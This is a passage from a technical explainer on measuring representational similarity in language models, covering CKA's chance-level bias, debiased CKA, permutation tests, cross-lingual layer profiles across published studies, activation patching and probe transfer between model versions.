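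$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{d+n}$$

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation that also covers sets of different widths. For equal widths it is $d/(d+n+1)$, which leads to these values:

| Number of texts | 768 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
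| 500 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 20,000 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Joining the vectors of several tokens raises chance similarity further. Acevedo and colleagues joined 20 tokens into 143,360-dimensional vectors, and at that size 2,500 unrelated random texts would score 0.98.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so their chance level is usually lower. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the exact average over all possible shuffles:

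$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{D_A\,D_B}}{n-1},\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of one set along its perpendicular directions of variation, and $D$ is the set's *effective dimension*. It equals 10 if ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and is close to 1 if one direction dominates. With 500 texts and an effective dimension of 25 in both languages, shuffled texts score only 0.05, even if the vectors have 4,096 coordinates.

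The residual stream has the same width at every layer, but its effective dimension can change with depth, and the baseline changes with it. A rise in raw CKA through the middle layers may therefore reflect only activations spreading over more directions. The formula may also explain the Amharic result. If the Uzbek and Amharic comparisons used the same number of sentences, shuffled scores of 0.25 and 0.41 imply that the Amharic model's effective dimension at that layer was about 2.7 times the Uzbek model's.

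Murphy and colleagues found the same inflation in real data when they compared two image-recognition networks with human brain recordings. For recordings made by magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, ordinary CKA was just as high after they shuffled the recordings. The scores rose through the layers of both networks with or without shuffling, so this seemingly informative pattern did not depend on which image a person had seen.

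Nearest-neighbour scores have a much lower chance level. With $n$ texts, the overlap among $k$ neighbours expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, which is 0.02 for ten neighbours and 500 texts. The baseline for an average of pairwise cosines depends on anisotropy and has no comparable bias.

### Debiased CKA

The inflation comes from comparing texts with themselves, so the usual correction leaves those terms out. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the two tables of inner products, computed before any centring, with their diagonals set to zero. The corrected numerator is an estimate of a quantity called HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion:

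$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}+\frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\,\sum_{i,j}\tilde L_{ij}}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\sum_{i,j,m}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{jm}\right]$$

The last two terms take the place of centring. *Debiased CKA* divides this by the square root of $\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}_u(L,L)$. It can be slightly negative.

Over all shuffles, debiased CKA averages exactly zero, and *From Plato to Aristotle* shows that its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, where $n$ is the number of texts. For 500 texts the standard deviation is about 0.003, so even a debiased score of 0.02 would be hard to attribute to chance. In the brain recordings, debiased CKA was slightly positive for the correctly ordered brain scans, and zero for both the correctly ordered magnetic recordings and the shuffled data.

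Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that CKA has some bias even when it is computed from unbiased estimates of HSIC, because it divides one estimate by the square root of the product of two others. When texts do correspond, the average CKA over many samples of texts can therefore differ from the value for an unlimited number of texts.

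Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) proved in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so no formula can completely remove the bias from estimates based on a sample of neurons. Their proof uses two networks and a probability $p$ that a neuron sampled from the second behaves like those in the first. The true CKA is $p/\sqrt{2p^2-2p+1}$. The average result of any formula applied to the recorded neurons is a polynomial in $p$, but the true CKA is not, so the two can't agree over any range of $p$.

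The proof treats the neurons as a random sample, as they are in brain recordings. In a language model, the researcher can read every coordinate, and only the texts are a sample. A similar argument should apply, because the average of any formula over random texts is also a polynomial in the texts' probabilities. But the theorem is no reason to think the bias is large. A quick check is to recompute the score on random halves of the texts. If the score barely changes, the result doesn't depend much on sample size.

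Reading only some of the neurons can cause a much larger error. Chun and colleagues show that it makes debiased CKA too low. With 200 neurons sampled from each of two perfectly matching sets whose effective dimension is 300, the expected score is about 0.40. Researchers should either keep all the MLP neurons or, if they sample to save memory, use Chun and colleagues' estimator, which corrects most of this error.

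Xiong and colleagues study a distance built from the same quantities, $\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)+\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)-2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)$, which does have an unbiased estimate. They don't recommend it over CKA in general. The distance depends on the scale of the activations, and the residual stream grows with depth, so the distance could rise across layers for that reason alone.

### Calibration by permutation

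Debiasing formulas exist only for some scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, from February 2026, offers a method for any of them. The researcher shuffles the pairing $K$ times and records the scores $s^{(1)}$ to $s^{(K)}$. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{k:\,s^{(k)}\ge s_{\text{obs}}\}}{K+1}$$

where $s_{\text{obs}}$ is the score for the true pairing. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(K+1)$, so a single shuffle, like the one Zhou and colleagues used for each pair of languages, provides a baseline but can't give a p-value below 0.5. With 200 shuffles the minimum is about 0.005.

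A p-value measures how strong the evidence is, and with thousands of texts even a trivial similarity will pass. The paper therefore also defines a calibrated score,

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau}\right)$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score and $\tau$ is a threshold that shuffled texts exceed about 5% of the time. This is the rescaled gap again, with a stricter baseline than the average shuffle. If the threshold is 0.89, a CKA of 0.90 becomes 0.09. If the threshold is 0.10, a CKA of 0.50 becomes 0.44.

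The February paper applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images and their captions. For each pair it took the highest score over all combinations of layers, then calibrated that maximum. Calibration reduced CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and Procrustes distance's from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbourhood overlap stayed near 0.85. These results are the basis for the earlier conclusion that improving models converge only on which inputs are close neighbours.

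*From Plato to Aristotle* replied in October that calibrating a maximum can itself erase a trend in CKA. The threshold for the maximum is close to the highest chance level among all pairs of layers, which may come from a different pair than the highest score. Suppose one pair scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.10 and another scores 0.42 with a threshold of 0.40. The maximum is 0.50, but its threshold is at least 0.40, so the calibrated score is at most 0.17. The first pair would score 0.44 if calibrated on its own. If larger models have layers with a higher effective dimension, their thresholds rise, which lowers their calibrated scores.

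The October paper measured this in four families of language models. The figures are rank correlations between model size and the highest CKA over layers, averaged over vision models:

| Model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration left the trend intact only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. At fixed layers in the middle and at the end of the network, CKA trended in the same direction before and after calibration in all four families. The paper therefore leaves global convergence as an open question.

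The reply also has weak points. Its LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends each rest on three model sizes. The researchers predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would not reverse if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it did, to −0.88. The results at fixed layers also depend on how the vectors were scaled beforehand. Still, the reply gives good reason not to rank models by the calibrated maximum of ordinary CKA. The p-value of the maximum remains valid, and debiased CKA avoids the problem because its chance level is zero at every layer.

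### What choosing the best layer costs

Reporting only the highest score across layers biases the result upward, even if the score is unbiased at each layer. Each score contains some noise, and the highest tends to come from a layer where noise raised the score. The expected excess grows slowly, at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ comparisons. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so 30 layers provide fewer than 30 independent comparisons. Comparing every layer of one 32-layer model with every layer of another involves 1,024 comparisons.

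Vicidomini's study of truth measured how much searching over 29 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B inflates the best layer's AUC, using 45 pairs of true and false statements. Vicidomini reran the whole analysis 200 times, including the search for the best layer, each time randomly swapping the labels within the pairs. The best layer's AUC averaged 0.588 instead of the 0.5 expected by chance, and it exceeded 0.664 in 5% of the runs. A researcher who found an AUC of 0.62 at the best layer and compared it with 0.5 would have mistaken noise for a real effect.

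The AUC with the true labels was 0.938, higher than in any of the 200 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain that result. Chance levels differ between datasets, however. On a harder set of 250 pairs, the best layer reached only 0.638. This is below the 0.664 threshold from the smaller set, but it beat all 200 label-swapped runs on its own data, presumably because a layer is less likely to score high by chance in a larger sample.

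Trying several pooling rules or similarity scores also makes a high result by chance more likely. If a researcher tries four pooling rules and three scores at each of 33 points in the network and reports the best combination, they have chosen it from 396 results.

### A permutation test that repeats the layer search

The remedy is to put the shuffled data through exactly the same search. For English and French sentences, the steps are:

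1. Before looking at any scores, fix the layers, pooling rules and similarity scores to try, and the summary to report, such as the highest debiased CKA over all layers.
2. Compute the summary for the true pairs. Call it $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Put the French sentences in a random order, moving questions only among questions and statements only among statements.
4. Use this same order at every layer, recompute all the scores, and take the summary again. Refit anything that depends on the pairing, such as a rotation.
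5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to get 999 shuffled summaries.
6. Count how many of them are at least as high as $T_{\text{obs}}$, add 1, and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value.

Using one order for all layers in step 4 preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers. A fresh order for each layer would make the layers independent and overstate how high the maximum can get by chance. Shuffling only rearranges stored vectors, so there is no need to run the model again.

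The groups in step 3 determine which explanations the test can rule out. If sentences are shuffled only with others that have the same ending and a similar length, neither feature can produce a low p-value. The February paper also warns that clustered samples need restricted shuffles. For example, when a dataset contains several sentences from each news article, shuffling within articles tests whether the model matches individual sentences and not just topics. Very small groups leave few possible orders, so the groups shouldn't be smaller than necessary.

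The shuffled maxima can also give a threshold for the whole layer profile. If 95% of them are below 0.01, any layer with a debiased CKA above 0.01 shows more similarity than chance, after allowing for the search. This works for debiased CKA and neighbourhood overlap because their chance levels are the same at every layer. With ordinary CKA, the layers with the highest effective dimension would set the threshold for all the others.

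Shuffling tests only whether each language corresponds to English at all. It doesn't give a fair estimate of the peak score or test whether French is closer to English than Chinese is. To estimate the peak, the researcher can choose the layer using half of the sentences and report its score on the other half. To compare the two languages, the researcher can repeatedly sample sentences at random with replacement, using the same sample for both languages, and recompute the difference between their debiased scores each time. If the difference changes sign in many of the samples, the ranking isn't reliable.

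## Comparing published layer profiles across languages

Many papers plot the similarity between languages at each layer of a model, and the curves often look alike. Readers have to work out what each study measured before they can judge whether two curves are evidence for the same thing. Such profiles appear in *LinguaMap* and in papers by Tezuka and Inoue and by Zeng and colleagues, and three other studies are useful for comparison.

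*Under the Shadow of Babel* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared English and Chinese versions of 400 short causal chains, such as a toaster heating, bread toasting and an aroma spreading. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) trained models to forget facts in one language and tested whether the models also forgot them in others. It used similarity profiles of translated questions to see which layers changed. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026) compared the experts that two models use for Hebrew with those they use for English.

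The table has two rows for Tezuka and Inoue because they used two scores.

| Study and models | Languages | Site | Token or pooling | Text endings | Score | Baseline | Shape of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LinguaMap*: BLOOM-7.1B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B | English with Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese | Residual stream | Mean over all tokens | Little weight in the average | Cosine | None in the profile | Early rise, high plateau, late fall |
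| Tezuka and Inoue: LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya Expanse-8B | English with Dutch, Italian, Japanese, Korean | Residual stream | Final token | Not stated | Cosine | Non-parallel pairs | Gap largest in the middle |
| Tezuka and Inoue: same models | Same | Residual stream | Final token | Not stated | Overlap of 5 nearest neighbours | Not stated | Peak in the middle |
| Wang and colleagues: Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat | English, Chinese | Residual stream | Final token of the causal chain | Examples end in "." and "。"; not stated whether that mark is the token read | Cosine, correct answers only | None | High in the last layers |
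| Xiang and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B | English with Chinese, German, Russian, Turkish | Residual stream | Final token of the prompt | Questions, some with an added instruction | Cosine | Unrelated questions, in the original model only | High for most layers, sharp late fall |
| Zeng and colleagues: BLOOM-7.1B | Nine, including English, Chinese and Arabic | MLP hidden units | Mean over all tokens | Little weight in the average | Cosine | Pairs with different meanings | Gap largest in the middle |
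| Bar Joseph and colleagues: Qwen3-30B-A3B, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | English, Hebrew | Expert routing | Total over all content tokens | Special and template tokens left out | Cosine | Random halves of one language | Lowest in the deepest layers |

The last row measures something different from the others. Bar Joseph and colleagues combined expert use over roughly 100,000 to 160,000 tokens per language, then computed one cosine similarity per layer between the two languages' totals. Shuffling the sentences wouldn't change this score, so it can show that a layer uses similar experts for both languages, but not that the model matches a sentence with its translation.

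### The shared middle region

In every study except Wang and colleagues', languages are closer in the middle layers than in the last. Acevedo and colleagues also found translations most similar in the central layers, using a different score and a shuffled control.

The two BLOOM profiles are particularly good evidence because they come from the same model and both average over tokens, but differ in most other ways. *LinguaMap* reports raw cosines from the residual stream for translated exam questions, while Zeng and colleagues use MLP hidden units, Bible verses and a baseline. Both find the middle region, so in BLOOM it doesn't seem to depend on where the activations are read or whether a baseline is used.

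Zeng and colleagues also computed a score that leaves out the effect of shared meaning. Using only verses with different meanings, they subtracted the average similarity between languages from the average similarity within a language. This score was higher in the first and last layers than in the middle, so the model's representations differ more by language at both ends of the network.

*LinguaMap*'s figures for Qwen3-32B are harder to interpret. From layer 6 to layer 55, the similarity to English was about 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. The averages include the first token, whose very large vector could produce this plateau by itself, and *LinguaMap* reports no comparison between unrelated prompts that would rule this out.

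The first token could even produce the ranking of languages. Suppose every prompt starts with the same vector of length 1,000, and each later token adds a vector of length 5 in a direction specific to its language. These directions are perpendicular to one another and to the first vector, so the prompts share no meaning. If the English prompt has 50 later tokens, the French one 60 and the Hindi one 150, the cosine similarity with the English prompt is 0.93 for French and 0.78 for Hindi. Hindi scores lower only because it has more tokens. Nobody has tested whether this happens in Qwen3-32B, but recomputing the profile without the first token would show whether it does.

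### Disagreements about the last layers

The studies differ in model, texts, site, position and score, so any explanation of why two of them disagree is an inference. Only an experiment that changes one choice at a time could confirm it. Differences within a study are easier to explain because the method stays the same.

*LinguaMap* compares BLOOM and Qwen3-32B using the same site, pooling and score. In BLOOM, similarity to English fell to 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi between layers 24 and 30. In Qwen3-32B, it fell only slightly after layer 55. This difference most likely comes from the models themselves. BLOOM answered 68% of the exam questions in the language of the prompt, compared with 45% for Qwen3-32B. Separating the languages before answering is less useful for a model that will write in English whatever the language of the prompt.

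Bar Joseph and colleagues found that the average Hebrew–English similarity of Nemotron's routing rose from 0.818 to 0.957 after further training on a corpus that was about 60% Hebrew and 40% English. They measured similarity the same way both times, so the training must be responsible for the rise. How far two languages diverge in a model therefore depends partly on how much of each it was trained on.

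An experiment by Xiang and colleagues also links the late fall to the language of the answer. When they told the model to answer non-English questions in English, similarity to the English questions stayed much higher in the last layers. However, they did this by adding the English sentence "You must only answer this question in English" to the end of each question. A German question was then followed by English text, so either the request or the language of the last words could explain the result. Making the same request in German would separate the two. This test would be useful even if a chat template gave every prompt the same final token, because the representation at that token can still depend on the words before it.

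Only Wang and colleagues found high similarity in the last layers. This may be partly because they read the vector at the end of the causal chain, before the question that follows it, so the model wasn't yet about to answer. The forward chains also all have the same frame ("Once …, …, then …"), which may make any two of them score highly, and the study has no unrelated pairs to compare with.

Their result may be consistent with the small gap that Tezuka and Inoue found in late layers, since a raw cosine can be high while the gap is small.

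Wang and colleagues included only pairs that the model answered correctly in both languages, but this selection is unlikely to explain the high scores. The model's accuracy was 91.0% in English and 91.2% in Chinese, so at least 82% of the pairs qualified. Even if the excluded pairs scored 0.5 lower on average, including them would reduce the overall average by less than 0.09. The selection is a bigger problem for the paper's conclusion that representations converge when reasoning succeeds, because the pairs the model got wrong might converge just as much. Supporting that conclusion would require a profile for those pairs too.

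The choice of token affects another of their results. They also reversed the chains, so that the text ends with the toaster heating instead of the aroma spreading. In the middle layers, a Chinese chain was less similar to its reversed Chinese version than to its English translation. But the translation ends with the same event as the original, while the reversed version ends with a different one. Some of the lost similarity may come from reading the vectors after different events. This doesn't explain why reversal had a smaller effect in English, where the last event also changes.

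### Disagreements about the first layers and about particular languages

Profiles differ in whether they start low or high. *LinguaMap*'s curves start at the embedding layer and rise steeply at first. Xiang and colleagues leave the embedding layer out of all their analyses, so they could miss a rise in the first block or two.

Bar Joseph and colleagues found lower similarity in the earliest layers of Qwen, but not of Nemotron. How the texts end can't explain this difference, because both models received the same texts and the totals cover every content token. But Nemotron combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry information along the text differently, and only 23 of its 52 layers have routers, so its first few readings may not correspond to the same stage of processing as Qwen's.

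Tezuka and Inoue found that Japanese and Korean didn't fully merge with English even in the middle layers, whereas *LinguaMap* reports a cosine of at least 0.95 for Japanese in Qwen3-32B. The models and pooling differ, but the different similarity measures alone could explain the disagreement. Tezuka and Inoue used principal component analysis, which subtracts the overall mean and plots the directions in which the vectors vary most. If the English and Japanese means have equal length and a cosine of 0.95, the distance between them is 0.32 times that length. When each language's sentence vectors lie closer to their own mean than that, the plot can show two separate clusters.

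Zhou and colleagues found a roughly flat CKA profile, which is compatible with all this because CKA is unaffected by any constant offset between languages. They also compared separately trained models, whose representations have no common region to enter or leave.

### An audit of one study

Tezuka and Inoue conclude that the first layers keep each language in a separate region, the middle layers bring the languages together, and the last layers separate them again. Three results support the claim about the first layers. In those layers, the similarity gap between parallel and non-parallel sentences is small, the languages form separate clusters, and each language's vectors occupy relatively few directions. An audit goes through the researchers' choices in the order they made them.

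1. The gap comes from Tatoeba, a collection of translated sentences, with 1,000 sentences per language. The clusters and the number of directions come from MKQA, a set of translated questions. The three results therefore describe different texts, and a problem with the endings in one dataset may not exist in the other.
2. The site is the residual stream after each of 32 blocks, which suits a question about where languages lie. If the states came from the standard `hidden_states` list, the last point follows the final normalisation and is best ignored.
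3. Tezuka and Inoue read the final token because they were interested in sentences and not individual words. In the first layers, though, attention has had little opportunity to bring the sentence to that position.
4. The paper doesn't state how the texts end. It also matters whether the tokeniser added a start marker, since without one a closing full stop can have very large activations in Mistral-7B.
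5. The gap isn't rescaled, so a large component common to all texts could shrink it at any depth. The nearest-neighbour score is a good check, because a common component affects it much less. With 1,000 sentences and five neighbours its chance level is only 0.005, and it also peaks in the middle layers of all three models.
6. For the non-parallel pairs, the researchers kept the English sentences and changed the sentences in the other language. They don't report matching questions with questions. Shared question marks would widen the gap in the first layers, so they can't explain why it is small there.
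7. The researchers didn't filter the sentences by whether the model answered correctly, and they show whole curves, so neither sample selection nor a search for the best layer is a concern.

The middle-layer peak is well supported, since it appears with two scores and in three models, and Zeng and colleagues found something similar when averaging across tokens. The low-layer result is much less well supported because of steps 3 and 4. The gap could be small at the final token even if the model represented the two sentences similarly at other positions.

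Endings could also explain why the vectors occupy so few directions. Tezuka and Inoue counted how many directions capture 95% of the vectors' total squared length, using a formula that doesn't subtract the mean. In the earlier toy case, the final token contributed a component of length 3, and the rest of the text contributed one of length 1 in a low layer and 9 in a high one. Suppose every text ends in the same token and the rest of the text spreads evenly over 400 directions in both layers. The count is then 201 in the low layer and 379 in the high one, even though the texts' content is arranged the same way in both.

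The clusters are harder to attribute to endings. Dutch and Italian, which use the same full stop and question mark as English, stayed close to English in the first layers. Japanese, which has its own full stop, was further away. But Korean was further away too, although it normally uses the same marks as English. If the questions ended with punctuation, the shared marks should have placed Korean near English. If they didn't, the final token would often be part of a Korean verb ending, which no English question shares, and this could explain Korean's distance. Counting the final tokens in each language would show which case applies.

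The best test of the low-layer result is to recompute the gap using the average over each sentence's words, leaving out the start marker and closing punctuation. This removes the effect of the ending if the closing mark is a separate token. The researcher should also subtract each language's mean from its representations. Japanese and Korean are the most useful languages for this test because they share few tokens with English apart from names and numbers.

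If the gap becomes large in the first layers, the original result was specific to the final token, and translations already resemble each other elsewhere in the sentence. If it stays small, the first layers contain little shared meaning. This seems more likely, because Zeng and colleagues also found a smaller gap in the first layers when they averaged over tokens. But the gap might become large several layers earlier than it does at the final token, which would make the shared region appear to begin earlier.

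## Testing whether similar activations do the same work

Similarity scores don't measure how later layers use the activations. Suppose a model answers yes or no according to the sign of one coordinate. Two activations share a component of length 20 and differ only in that coordinate, which is +1 in one and −1 in the other. Their cosine is 399/401, or 0.995, but the model gives opposite answers. Activations with a very low cosine can also do the same work. The activations of a model and its sign-flipped copy, described earlier, have a cosine of −1, but each model could continue the other's computation once the signs are flipped back.

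### High scores without shared answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models. They computed CKA at the last input token between every pair of the 14 smaller models. In the middle layers, CKA averaged 0.951 on problems where the two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same answer. It was also higher when both were wrong (0.959) than when both were right (0.897).

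The order of these figures is uncertain, because the groups differ in size and ordinary CKA tends to be higher in small samples. But untrained models also scored higher with one another (0.864) than trained models did (0.612), so models can have a high CKA here without shared reasoning or any training. Even an untrained network might group the problems by layout, since they came from four benchmarks.

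CKA was 0.000 at the embedding layer. Usama and Chang attribute this to the models' different vocabularies, but ordinary CKA is normally above zero even for unrelated texts. A more likely reason is that every prompt ended in the same token, so the activations at that layer did not vary.

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small image networks to recognise handwritten digits. In half of them, an extra training term pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate, and by CKA the specialised networks were as similar to the ordinary ones as the ordinary ones were to each other (0.976). But the specialised networks processed digits along more separate pathways and did worse on heavily blurred images (28% against 32%). These aren't language models, but the experiment shows that CKA can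 miss a change in how a network does its task.

### Activation patching step by step

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. To test the vector at a country's name, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a donor prompt, "The capital of Spain is", and a recipient prompt, "The capital of France is".
2. Run the model on the donor prompt and store the residual stream at "Spain" after block $\ell$.
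3. Run the model on the recipient prompt and record the probabilities of "Madrid" and "Paris".
4. Run the recipient prompt again, replacing the vector at "France" with the stored one, and let the remaining blocks compute as usual.
5. Compare the two probabilities with those from step 3.

If "Madrid" becomes more likely and "Paris" less likely, the stored vector contains something that later layers use to determine the answer. Some experiments replace the vector at every layer from $\ell$ onwards so later blocks can't undo the change.

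*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) patched Llama 2 7B while it translated single words. In one example, the recipient prompt asked for the Chinese word for "lemon" and the donor prompt asked for the Italian word for "book". The recipient's final-token vector was replaced with the donor's, one layer at a time. Up to layer 11, the model gave the Chinese for "lemon". From about layer 12 to 16 it gave "limone", the Italian for "lemon", and after that "libro", the Italian for "book". The output language therefore reaches the final token at an earlier layer than the concept does.

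In the early layers, a patching test can miss a formatting confound. Swapping the final token's vectors there changed nothing. In follow-up tests, Dumas and colleagues found that before layer 11 this token held information about the prompt template and nothing specific to the translation task. Because donor and recipient shared a template, the swap had almost nothing to change. The cosine between the two vectors could be high for the same reason, so the patch would seem to confirm the similarity score, though neither result would show that the prompts' meanings are interchangeable.

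They also patched at the last token of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer onwards. The model then expressed the donor's concept in the recipient's output language, for example by giving the Chinese word for "book". Averaging the donor vectors over prompts in five input languages worked better than using one. Averaging over different prompts in the same languages didn't help, so the gain doesn't come merely from smoothing out noise. This is good evidence that the model can use what the vectors for a word have in common across languages.

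A patch needs controls, because almost any disturbance changes the output a little. In the Spain and France example, these are:

| Vector placed at "France" | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The recipient's own vector | The output shouldn't change; if it does, the code is wrong |
| A random vector with typical mean and variation | Whether any disturbance raises "Madrid" |
| The vector for Italy, an unrelated donor | Whether any other country raises "Madrid" |
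| The vector for Spain from the same model | How well the method works without crossing models (the *within-model ceiling*) |

### Carrying a fact from an English model to a German one

Zhou and colleagues used patching to test whether separately trained models can use each other's activations. The Goldfish models they studied have 12 blocks and a width of 768, and each was trained on one language. For each pair of languages, they fitted a Procrustes rotation at every layer. They represented each of about 5,000 parallel sentences by a position-weighted average of its activations and held out a fifth of the sentences for testing. At the final layer, the target vector nearest to a rotated test sentence was its translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation. Unrestricted linear maps came closer to the target vectors on average but matched sentences to their translations less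 often (81.4%).

They then applied these rotations, without refitting them, to 30 countries and their capitals. They ran the English model on a prompt such as "The capital of Spain is" and stored the vector at the last token of the country's name. They rotated this vector and placed it at the country's name in a German prompt such as "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist", at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. The 30 countries give 870 ordered pairs of different countries. A patch succeeded if it raised the German model's log-probability for the capital of the country in the English prompt, which is Madrid in this example.

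Patching rotated vectors from the English model into the German model succeeded 85% of the time. The ceiling, measured by patching in the German model's own vector for the donor country, was 98%. Across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, rotated vectors succeeded 66% to 85% of the time, against ceilings of 76% to 98%. Random vectors with the English model's mean and covariance succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English vectors clearly less than half.

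Zhou and colleagues chose the starting layer separately for each language to separate the rotation from the controls, which favours the rotation. For seven types of fact between English and German they fixed it at layer 2 instead, and the success rate for capitals fell from 85% to 79.7%:

| Fact | Pairs | Within-model ceiling (%) | Rotated English vector (%) | Random vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
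| Country to capital | 870 | 97.6 | 79.7 | 48.5 |
| City to country | 870 | 96.2 | 74.7 | 43.3 |
| Country to continent | 398 | 87.9 | 53.3 | 5.3 |
| Landmark to city | 450 | 76.7 | 60.7 | 38.9 |
| Work to author | 132 | 54.5 | 47.0 | 17.4 |
| Work to composer | 56 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 64.3 |
| Invention to inventor | 56 | 55.4 | 69.6 | 39.3 |

The rotated vector beat the random one every time, and their 95% intervals overlap only for composers. But the intervals treat the pairs as independent, even though 56 pairs come from only eight facts. That may be why the rotation beats the "ceiling" in the last two rows. The continent row shows that 50% isn't a general chance level, so the random vector is the better comparison.

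The paper overstates these successes by describing them as flipping the German model's prediction. Raising Madrid's probability from 1% to 2% counts as a success even if the model still answers "Paris". Zhou and colleagues applied a stricter test to the unrestricted linear map, checking whether the donor's capital gained more probability than the recipient's. They rejected that map because it tended to raise both. The rotation's success rates don't require the donor's capital to gain more than the recipient's.

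They also don't report a test with an unrelated donor. Any country's vector might weaken "Paris" and so raise every other capital, including Madrid. The random vectors don't rule this out because they don't represent countries. Rotating Italy's vector and checking whether Madrid still rises would show whether this happens. Every prompt in a language also uses the same wording, so the rotated vector may work only in that kind of sentence. Taking the donor vector from "Spain exports olive oil" would test this.

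Even with these controls, a successful patch wouldn't show that the two models look up capitals in the same way. The patch is applied at the country's name, so it may transfer only the country's identity, and the German model can then supply the capital itself. A failed patch is also hard to interpret. When Zhou and colleagues patched only the last token at a single layer, even a vector from the same model had almost no effect.

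### When patching and similarity select different parts

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared the two approaches on seven relations, such as antonyms. The prompts were open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions involving another language, or multiple-choice questions. The researchers gave each attention head two scores. The first was how much patching in the head's output restored the right answer. The second was how well similarities between its outputs grouped prompts by relation, regardless of format. In each of four models, at most four heads ranked in the top 20 on both scores.

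The heads chosen by patching had nearly perpendicular combined outputs on open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same relation. In one test, the researchers took these heads' antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts and added it to Llama-3.1-70B's activations for an open-ended question about "salty". This raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points. The vector from the heads chosen by similarity instead raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. Patching had found heads that affect the answer, but their outputs encoded the prompt's format as well as the relation.

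Opiełka and colleagues read the vectors at the last token of each prompt. The open-ended prompts end in a colon and the multiple-choice ones in an opening bracket, so some of the difference between formats may come from the ending. Patching within one format can't reveal this, because both runs have the same ending. When the researchers patched across formats, they found the same influential heads as before, so these heads can contribute to the answer in both formats even though their outputs differ.

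### Probes that survive a rotation

Tools built on one model's activations can also remain useful on a successor whose activations have shifted. In October 2026, Tsatsos trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was a chat model, and the other was *distilled* from DeepSeek-R1, meaning its developers fine-tuned the base model on R1's outputs.

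The direction from the average activation on harmless prompts to the average on harmful ones rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the XSTest prompts and −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set. In the distilled models, directions based on unrelated features, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

A turn of this size needn't do much damage. If the probe's scores for each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the class averages are $d'$ spreads apart, then

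$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the simplest case, a turn of $\theta$ multiplies $d'$ by $\cos\theta$. With an AUC of 0.90 and a turn of 30 degrees, the AUC falls only to 0.87. The probes did better than this on the distilled models, keeping 88% to 98% of the available separation where the angles predicted 82% to 86%. Some of the movement was probably in directions the probes ignore.

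Probe transfer is evidence that a classifier can still read the same information in the same way, but not that the model uses it. Usama and Chang also trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, then transferred them between models. The transferred probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probes relied on changed only 5.5% of answers on problems that most models solved. This small effect isn't very surprising, because a probe for correctness may detect how hard a problem is, which needn't determine the model's answer.

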